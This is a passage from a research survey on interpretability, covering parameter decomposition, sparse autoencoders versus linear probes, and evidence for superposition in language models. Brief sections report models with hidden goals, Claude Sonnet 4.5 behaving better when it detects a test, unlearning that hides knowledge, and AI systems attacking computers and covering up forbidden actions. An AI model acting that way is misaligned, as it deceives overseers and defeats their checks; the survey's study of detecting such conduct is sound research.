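Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 stayed live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million:

| Layer | Live parts | Parts in use on an average token | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 3,072 |
| 2 | 848 | 18.9 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 3,072 |
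| 4 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 3,072 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205 | 12,288 |

There are fewer live parts than neurons, although the parts also cover the attention layers. Of the 848 live parts in layer 2, 386 are in the attention matrices and 462 are in the MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons.

This seems far from a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. Linda Linsefors, a co-author of the paper, has brought the count into the debate over superposition. But it isn't a count of features. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts in their decompositions did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was strongly positive or negative along v. The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. With only the important parts switched on, the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Some of the missing ability could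 come from rare mechanisms.

Many individual parts are easy to interpret. In the second attention layer, one responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be". When a language model had to pick out the example that didn't belong with a part's other examples, it did about as well as it did for transcoder latents. The method can also find functions spread across several attention heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one part that was active on 97% of tokens, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Its largest weights were in a head that attends mostly to the previous token, but it also had sizeable weights in other heads.

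They also changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing the direction that a single part writes. They argue that this sort of direct edit is difficult with a dictionary of activations.

### Cost, scale and uniqueness

The largest model in the open dictionary collection Gemma Scope 2 has about 400 times as many parameters as the one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. VPD must run the model repeatedly to search for damaging combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that scaling it up will require better engineering and probably better search methods. Decomposing a model only for a narrow set of inputs would take less compute. At equal sparsity, VPD harmed the model less than transcoders with their usual training, but it had no clear advantage when the methods were trained on the same objectives.

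The parts also fail a harder version of VPD's own test. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts, the divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations of these parts wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, but they don't want to require complete robustness, because a long enough search can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

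A more basic objection is that weights alone don't compute anything interesting, since without nonlinearities all the layers would reduce to a single matrix. VPD finds a short description of the weights that each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and they have made only a preliminary study of how the parts interact at the neurons. Turner and colleagues add that the connections between these parts also pass through the residual stream, so those connections should contain interference weights too.

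The evidence that the decomposition is unique is better than for ordinary dictionaries but incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with between half and four times as many available parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition), whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. But two runs could use the same number of parts and still divide the weights differently. For example, copying a point in a plane takes two parts, and any two perpendicular axes work equally well if the points are spread evenly in all directions. The preference for rarely needed parts can favour one pair when the data are less symmetrical. Bushnaq and colleagues chose that preference because it worked, and say there is still no principled measure of how simple a part is.

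## The view that a dictionary is a tool and not a list of true parts

The views so far are all about which parts a network is really made of. A more modest view is that a dictionary is worth training if it helps people find or change things in a network, even if another dictionary would divide the same activations differently. Many researchers moved towards this view in 2025, after several teams compared SAEs with much simpler methods and found that the SAEs usually did worse.

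### The weak and strong feature hypotheses

Some of the reasoning predates those tests. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two readings of the linear representation hypothesis. On the weak reading, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while on the strong reading, all or nearly all are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the evidence for the weak reading is good, but that finding more features that are directions does little to establish the strong one.

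Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If this assumption and the strong reading both hold, a long enough list of latents would completely describe the network. Someone could then check a model's safety by going through the list, an idea known as enumerative safety.

Smith gives several reasons for doubt. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A network could store a variable like this along a direction, but someone looking only at the texts that activate it would probably find no pattern. A latent's meaning can also depend on context. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one circuit, although their strongest activations across the dataset suggested something more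 specific.

A dictionary can also get wider without explaining more. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A wide dictionary could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, which would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

Smith's most general argument is that a network's behavior may reflect knowledge that isn't represented anywhere in particular. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess player might look up a stored rule for how knights move, or might have many separate habits that together produce legal knight moves, none of which contains the rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search led to better positions, without storing that reason in any internal variable. But AlphaZero runs its search outside its neural network,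 and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example therefore shows that a system can work this way, but doesn't show that language models do.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and called the strong hypothesis wrong. Smith relies mainly on a regress argument. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This argument seems less decisive than Smith suggests, because a defender can answer that the network computes each feature from simpler ones, starting from the input tokens, and that none of these has to understand anything.

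The strong hypothesis is at least falsifiable. In the discussion below the essay, Smith says that a structure that clearly has a function but can't be described in terms of directions would count against it. Smith gives the circles reported by Engels and colleagues as an example, though these count only against the claim that features are one-dimensional.

How much this matters depends on what the dictionary is for. If only the weak hypothesis is true, researchers can still use a dictionary to find a worrying representation, but not finding one doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

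### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known test in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They wanted a task they could score without reference to interpretability, so they chose detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful.

Researchers compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with a linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. They expected the probe to do better on prompts like those in its training data, since it learns from labels and can use any direction. They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit coincidences.

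The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. To make some examples harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to harmful requests and put other harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The 3,850 unfamiliar test examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent instructions.

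The score was AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

- The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.
- No single latent could fit even the training data well.
- Classifiers using roughly 5 to 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.
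- A linear probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The last result is the most informative about the dictionary, because that probe could use every latent. The SAE failed to reconstruct some information in the activations that helps with unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that the SAEs had seen too little chat data, but training them further on real conversations closed only about half the gap between the SAE classifiers and the linear probe.

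### Other comparisons with simple methods

Because a single task could be a poor match for SAEs, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They concentrated on conditions where a dictionary ought to help: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. They tested whether a researcher who already has several ordinary methods gains anything by adding SAE probes. SAE probes won on some datasets, but the researchers found no way to combine them with the ordinary methods that consistently beat the ordinary methods alone.

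Kantamneni and colleagues had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly finding promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. For example, a team at Anthropic had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when it used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach could beat a probe on a single token, but did not systematically beat a probe that uses attention to combine information from the whole prompt.

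AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested methods for steering models and for detecting concepts in them. Prompting steered the model better than any method that changed its activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation vector for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

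Kantamneni and colleagues list earlier studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, find misaligned features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns). They point out that each study examines a single example and that the comparisons vary in rigour. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on the bias task too.

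The *Takeaways* post warns that reconstruction error, which most SAE research tried to improve, may be a poor guide to any of this. Average interpretability can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe a dictionary in which most latents each fire on one specific pair of words, while the rest reconstruct the whole activation vector in an unintelligible way. With 15,000 latents of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, 94% of the latents would be easy to explain, but almost none of those active on a given token would be. They recommend weighting each latent's interpretability score by how often it fires.

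### What losing to a probe shows

Labels give the probe an advantage on familiar data, so the result on unfamiliar prompts is more informative. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for that result, only some of which involve faults in the dictionary.

The SAE may have learned the relevant features badly or missed some of them. The loss in the reconstruction test supports this explanation, and better training might fix the problem.

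Alternatively, "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case a classifier that uses only a few latents would do poorly even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose 100 independent features each give weak evidence of harm, averaging 0.3 standard deviations higher for harmful prompts. If each feature has its own latent and values follow a bell curve, a classifier that uses five latents reaches an AUROC of about 0.68, while one that uses all 100 reaches about 0.98. The linear probe can add up all 100. This can't be the whole explanation for DeepMind's result, though, because a few latents were enough on familiar prompts.

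A perfect dictionary would also contain latents for misleading properties of the data. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless dataset contained questions, so one of the best latents for separating the two datasets seemed to be one that detected question marks. That latent may well have matched a real feature of the network, but it was the wrong one to use.

Losing to a probe is evidence that a dictionary is a worse tool for detecting a concept we can already name, but we learn little from it about whether the network has features or how many. The probe's success also doesn't show that its direction is a feature, since the direction could be a mixture of many. Smith and colleagues conclude that, whatever the explanation, the result is evidence against SAEs being the right tool for what they want to do. They add that no single failure is strong evidence, but that if SAEs were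 a big advance, realistic tasks where they win should be easier to find.

### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

A labelled probe can only be trained for a concept that someone already knows to label. Kenny Peng and colleagues base their 2025 defence of dictionaries, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, on this limitation. They argue that most of the mixed record is explained by what dictionaries were used for, with the failures in acting on known concepts and the successes in discovering unknown ones.

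The question-mark latent is a small example. The DeepMind team wasn't looking for it, and doubts it would have noticed the problem using only linear probes unless it had read through the data by hand. The team removed the formatting differences between the datasets before running the comparison, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE had also benefited from it. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent for grammatical correctness that agreed with the true labels of a standard grammar dataset about as well as the dataset's own noisy labels did. But they could also find such problems by looking at the ordinary text that most activated a linear probe, so a dictionary was convenient here but not essential.

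The more impressive discoveries are about models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, pick out three:

- **Known and unknown names.** Some latents indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing in the text. Such a signal could help explain when a model admits ignorance and when it invents an answer.
- **A hidden goal.** Researchers fine-tuned a model to pursue a secret goal and asked others, who had not been told what it was, to find it. SAEs helped to extract the goal.
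- **Planning ahead.** Using a kind of transcoder, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhyming words before it starts writing the line that will end with one.

The hidden goal is the best test of the three because the researchers knew the right answer and the investigators did not. The exercise shows that an SAE can uncover a hidden goal, but not that an SAE is necessary, since searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative. It is harder to argue that a simpler method would have found the planning, because someone would have to suspect planning before building a labelled dataset for it.

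It is hard to measure how good a method is at discovery, because researchers publish the cases that worked and rarely report the hours they spent reading latents that led nowhere. A sensible approach is to use the dictionary to form hypotheses and then test them with labelled data and interventions, which don't depend on the dictionary being right.

Neurons are an alternative to dictionaries for this job, and they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested hide dangerous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. If a dictionary is only a tool, the extra training it needs has to be weighed against results like these.

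### DeepMind and Anthropic change priorities

Smith and colleagues cited their negative results as one reason their team was putting less effort into fundamental SAE research, and speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the wider change at Google DeepMind, from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

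They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to reconstruct activations better with fewer active latents. They say that in the first six months they learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a given improvement would make possible. They learned far more from tasks such as the one on harmful requests. They conclude that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that anyone who already knows what to study is better off building a dataset for it.

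Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering vectors on this problem, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

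Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed. They accept that important insights may come from undirected research, and say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. One critic of the post replied that choosing projects by expected impact steers people away from major scientific discoveries, which tend to come from curiosity. The negative results can't settle this dispute, because they are about what SAEs can do now.

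Anthropic kept developing SAEs for longer. Its June 2026 updates introduced the turn-averaged SAE and called SAEs a valuable tool. But on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models into interpretable components and explaining how these work together. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

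A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons for this view concern what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what goes on inside. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led a model to act as it did without waiting for a complete list of its parts.

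## Whether trained networks really pack features together

Toy networks pack features together when the features are sparse enough. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* describes the evidence that real language models do the same as only indirect. The evidence is mainly that sparse autoencoders succeed in finding interpretable directions. That success is a poor test of packing because researchers choose the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues gave theirs more latents than the layer had neurons because they already believed that the layer used superposition.

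Polysemantic neurons don't prove packing either, because they also appear without it when feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues propose counting recoverable features instead. Their "packing degree" is the number of features a decoder can recover divided by the number of dimensions, so a value above 1 means the layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. To calculate it, researchers must first choose the type of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the acceptable error.

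Whether a network appears to pack in more features than it has dimensions can depend on the choice of decoder. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, a linear readout recovered 522 words from 800 dimensions, a packing degree of 0.65 words per dimension. Including the 4,073 words that needed a nonlinear readout raises it to 5.7.

Nobody can yet do this count for a language model, because there is no full list of its features. Researchers have instead tested for features they could name in advance, or looked for side effects that packing should produce.

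### Word senses and word pairs

The oldest evidence comes from word vectors. Each word has a single vector, so the vector for "tie" has to cover both the clothing and the drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proposed that a word's vector is a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and that different words share directions (*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*). For example, the clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" should both lie near one clothing direction.

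They used sparse coding to find about 2,000 directions, more than the word vectors had dimensions, and represented each word's vector with at most five of them. Those directions usually matched distinct senses of the word, with some mistakes. Most of the weights were positive although the method didn't require it, which makes sense if a word can't have a negative amount of a meaning. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), the method captured English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker, and significantly better than clustering methods.

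This is a fairer test than an interpretability score, because people can list a word's senses without looking at the vectors. But Sanjeev Arora and colleagues chose both the dictionary size of 2,000 and the limit of five directions per word, and raising that limit often added directions that matched no sense. The sums are also unsurprising, because a word vector summarises all the contexts in which the word appears and so should be close to an average over its senses. This may still be packing, but the vectors are a table of averages, and no later layer has to recover the senses from them.

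In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on small sets of neurons in language models. They found combinations of early-layer neurons that detected word pairs such as "social security", although each neuron also responded to unrelated things. For example, suppose three neurons all fire for one word pair, and each also fires, independently, for 2% of other pairs. Any one of them is a poor detector, but all three fire together on only about 8 in a million other pairs. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the findings as superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons for high-level features in middle layers.

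This is the most direct evidence of packing in MLP neurons, but it doesn't show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with fewer features than neurons could also have mixed neurons whose combinations are informative, if its features didn't align with individual neurons. English has far more common word pairs than an early layer has neurons, so packing is plausible. Showing it would require a single decoder that recovers more pairs than the layer has neurons. Even then, some of the pairs might be recoverable without training, since a linear readout can also detect pairs in a wide enough layer with random weights.

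### Loss and width

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, explain this curve by interference between features. They trained toy models with up to 10,240 features, in which the i-th most common feature typically occurred with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means that a few features dominate. They controlled the amount of packing separately from the data, using a training term that either shrank the feature vectors or pulled their lengths towards 1.

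When the term shrank the directions, networks stored the most frequent features and ignored the rest. In the ideal case, a network of width d stores d features, and its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others, which falls as 1/d^(α−1). When the term pulled directions towards length 1, every feature had one, and the loss came from interference, which grows with the squared overlaps between directions. If there are many more directions than dimensions, these squares average about 1/d at best, so doubling the width halves the loss. Here is how much wider a network has to be to halve its loss under the rules that Liu and colleagues found:

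| Skew of feature frequencies (α) | Little packing | Strong packing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 32 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 1.4 times |

Strongly packed networks therefore follow almost the same curve across a range of data, and only very skewed frequencies change it.

Liu and colleagues studied real models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature whose direction is the row of the output matrix that turns the final residual stream into that token's score. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^(0.91 ± 0.04), and earlier results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of about 0.88. The strong-packing rule predicts an exponent of 1,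 because token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1.

The smallest GPT-2 represents 50,257 tokens in a 768-dimensional residual stream, so the token directions have to overlap, with an average squared overlap of at least about 0.0013. Random directions would give 1/768, which is about the same, so the 1/d pattern doesn't show that the model had to learn an arrangement. Tokens are also an easy case for superposition, because only one of them comes next. We can infer little from their overlaps about how many concepts share the stream halfway through the network.

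The exponent is even weaker evidence. Wider models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to those layers falls at a similar rate. They also mention another theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/width. In that theory, many units do the same task with independent noise, and a wider network averages out more of the noise. They think this applies mainly to networks with spare capacity. Telling the explanations apart would require varying the packing in a language model while keeping its width fixed, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy model.

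### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Interference could explain why such inputs exist, because tiny changes to thousands of features can add up in the readout of another feature.

If a network stores 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as the coherence bound allows, each feature leaks about 4.1% of its strength into any other feature's readout. An attacker can target one feature by changing each of the other 4,095 by 0.0047, with signs chosen so that the leaks add up. This shifts the target's readout by 4,095 × 0.0047 × 0.041 ≈ 0.79. The combined change has a length of 0.3, and a change of that length to the target feature alone would shift its readout by only 0.3.

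In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose with sparsity, closely following the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to extend this result to real networks, because vulnerability there has compelling explanations that don't involve superposition. One is that having many inputs is enough to make a network vulnerable. The output of a detector that adds up 10,000 pixels with weights of ±0.01 shifts by 1 if every pixel changes by 0.01 in the right direction, even though the detector reads only one feature.

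Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training the models to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only the effect of training against attacks, which could have another explanation. Such training might make a network discard fragile features, which would leave it more robust and with fewer features to pack, even if interference between features had never made it vulnerable.

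Superposition is also hard to measure in a network like ResNet18, because nobody knows the network's true features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring it with sparse autoencoders, but then the result may depend on the dictionary.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* mostly avoids this difficulty by using narrow layers that force a network to pack features together. Correlations in the inputs influenced which features overlapped, and the overlaps determined which attacks worked. Models trained on similar data can end up with similar overlaps, which explains why an attack on one model often works on another. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. If that is right, a network's vulnerability is only weak evidence that it packs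 features together.

### Mixed neurons with room to spare

Neurons can also mix features by accident, which is called incidental polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* recounts a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even if a network has more neurons than features. At the start, one neuron happens to respond to a feature slightly more than the others do. Pressures such as regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations, can then concentrate the feature on that neuron, and two features may end up on the same neuron.

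Such collisions are common. If each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 200 neurons, about 39% of the features share a neuron with at least one other, even though 100 neurons would be enough to give each feature its own. With roughly 5,000 neurons, the expected number of colliding pairs would fall to one.

Packing, unlike accidental sharing, results from a shortage of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) describes a trade-off in which giving one feature more of a network's limited dimensions leaves less for the others. That trade-off disappears once there is a dimension for every feature, but accidental sharing can continue well beyond that point. Training the same network at several widths could therefore help distinguish packing from accidental sharing.

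Mixing features can also lower the training loss without any packing. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron helps prediction most by firing for two of four situations.

A neuron can seem to mix concepts because it responds to a word with several senses. One that detects the word "bank", for example, will fire on texts about rivers and texts about money. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used words with several senses to test neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form. In each layer of GPT-2, 18–32% of active SAE latents failed to separate different senses of a word, and the share was nearly the same in a dictionary four times as wide. If the senses were separate features that the narrower dictionary had too few latents to represent, the wider one should have separated more of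 them.

Architecture seems to matter too, since Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of last-layer neurons in the retrained InceptionV1. Neurons can become mixed in so many ways that we couldn't infer how much packing there is even from a reliable count of mixed neurons.

### Packing in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argued that typical transformers have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The claim is limited to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare does not have to pack features together.

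One of Linsefors's reasons is that packing features everywhere would cause too much noise. With 12 active features in 512 dimensions, the typical interference was about 0.15 of a feature's strength. If 12 layers each added an independent error of this size and nothing removed it, the total would be 0.15 × √12 ≈ 0.52, enough to confuse active features with inactive ones. A neuron that represents only one feature could remove much of the noise by not responding to weak signals.

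Linsefors argues that the residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do, and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 support this. Its 12 layers each have 3,072 neurons, all writing to a stream of 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron represented exactly one thing, their output directions would have to overlap. I find no comparable pressure on the neurons to compress.

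This is probably the best argument that features are packed together in the residual stream, because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. It isn't proof, because many neurons could write much the same thing, and later layers might not read their outputs separately.

Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors from packed neurons would probably not be worthwhile. Some evidence suggests that language models do correct errors. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress interference without suppressing features, so it should react less to a push in an arbitrary direction than to a push along a feature direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* proposes this as a test. In experiments on the residual stream, language models did react more to pushes along candidate feature directions than to pushes in other directions.

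The directions are only candidate features, and a network might be more sensitive to any direction in which its activations normally vary, whether or not it packs features together. The result also fits Linsefors's position, because if features are packed together in the stream, the neurons that read it must not respond to the interference, even if each neuron handles only one feature.

Linsefors's last reason is that VPD found fewer live parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. One layer with 3,072 neurons had only 462. But a gap that large is a problem for the argument. If the layer had only 462 things to compute, it was far below full capacity, and Linsefors's claim doesn't apply to it. If it was near full capacity, either the parts must be coarser than features or VPD must have missed some, so the count can't rule out packing.

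Training seems to have packed features together in the neurons of at least one toy network, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with an unusual loss.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors considers the objection that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. This is a problem only if each fact needs its own neuron, but neurons have many weights. In the smallest GPT-2, each MLP neuron has 768 input and 768 output weights.

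*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models store F facts in roughly F log F parameters. This is the best possible rate up to a constant factor, and the paper gives a formula for building an MLP that achieves it without training. The rate makes sense because choosing one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits, so storing F facts takes F log₂ F bits. A million facts need about 20 million bits, which would fit in about 13,000 neurons of GPT-2's size if each weight held one bit.

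Those facts would still have to share neurons, with about 77 facts per neuron, but a shared neuron can still have a clear meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Suppose 20 neurons each represent one property, such as "athlete", "American" or "called Michael", and each person activates a different set of three. There are 1,140 possible sets. Adding up one person's three neurons gives 3 for that person and at most 2 for anyone else, so 20 neurons with one clear meaning each can distinguish 1,140 people.

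This layer has 1,140 features if each person counts as one, and 20 if only the properties count. The packing degree is 57 in the first case, since the directions overlap and one decoder recovers them all, and 1 in the second. Part of the disagreement about MLP neurons is therefore about which variables to count. A useful test is whether the variables can still be read when several are active at once. Two people with no properties in common activate six neurons, and the readouts then detect 20 people, 18 of them wrongly, although the properties can still be read perfectly.

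### Measurements that would decide it

To test whether the residual stream packs features together, researchers could list more properties of text than the stream has dimensions, before looking at any activations. No property should be just a combination of others. The smallest GPT-2 has a 768-dimensional residual stream, so 2,000 properties would be plenty. The test texts should contain these properties in varied combinations, several at a time. Researchers would then train a decoder on activations from some of the texts and count how many properties it recovers to a stated accuracy in the rest. If it recovers more than 768, the stream is packed. Repeating the test on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the packing is due to training.

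An MLP layer needs a stricter test, because it can pass on packed information from the residual stream without computing anything new. Researchers would have to exclude every property that the same kind of decoder can already read from the layer's input, then compare the number of remaining properties with the number of neurons. A result between one and two properties per neuron might only mean that neurons use positive and negative activations to represent different properties.

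Researchers can most easily get the list of properties right in small transformers trained on artificial text, because they write the text's rules themselves. They could use rules that each need a separate detector, such as a particular response to each of many unrelated word pairs, and keep adding them until there are more rules than neurons. If Linsefors is right, the network should start to drop or merge rules at about that point. If the network can pack features together, it should keep learning new rules, and each neuron should come to serve several unrelated ones.

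## Whether wider dictionaries settle on one set of features

Researchers can test Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an ideal set of features by training several dictionaries on the same activations. If a layer has separate features, a wider dictionary should contain the latents of a narrower one, plus latents for features that the narrower one missed. Two dictionaries of the same width should also learn the same latents from different random starting weights.

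Real dictionaries only partly pass these tests. But failing them doesn't show that the features don't exist, because the training objective can reward a dictionary for splitting or mixing features even when we know exactly what the features are.

### Splitting

When a dictionary gets wider, one latent often becomes several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, turn into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's earlier collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and found separate latents for capital L and lowercase l at the start of a word. This kind of splitting does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise and each may match something the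 network distinguishes.

Splitting can also occur when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so there were only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. A wider dictionary can therefore reach a lower loss without finding any new features.

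### Absorption

In a more troublesome kind of splitting, the original latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires there instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. They call this feature absorption, and it happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

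A small calculation shows why the sparsity penalty favors combining a general feature with a specific one. Suppose every word starting with S adds a direction s to the activations, and "short" also adds a direction t, where s and t are perpendicular and have length 1. One dictionary has a latent for each direction, so "short" activates both. The other keeps the latent for s but replaces t with the combined direction (s + t)/√2, which also has length 1. Its latent for s measures the activation along s − t, where the contributions of s and t cancel for "short", so only the combined latent is active.

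| Word | Activation vector | Strengths with separate latents | Strengths with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | s | 1 and 0, total 1 | 1 and 0, total 1 |
| "short" | s + t | 1 and 1, total 2 | 0 and 1.41, total 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but absorption lowers the total strength for "short" from 2 to 1.41. Partial absorption gives a total in between, so training can lower the total steadily by increasing absorption. A TopK dictionary doesn't penalize total strength, but absorption lets it represent "short" with one active latent and use the spare one elsewhere.

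Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result without fixed lengths, where the total falls from 2 to 1. As Shi and colleagues point out, the proof compares dictionaries within only one family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. The example also doesn't require superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular and each could have its own latent. Absorption is therefore a fault of the training objective and isn't evidence for or against the network packing features together.

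In a toy experiment, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues trained a dictionary of four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only with another, the dictionary showed the absorption in the table. If the strength of the broader feature varied, its latent still fired weakly on the joint inputs, at about 0.2 instead of 1, because the combined latent mixes the two directions in a fixed ratio that the broader latent has to correct.

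The "short" example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The "starts with S" latent is a fairly good detector, with an F1 score of 0.81 (misses and false alarms both lower the score, and 1 is perfect). On "short", the other latent has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction but fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

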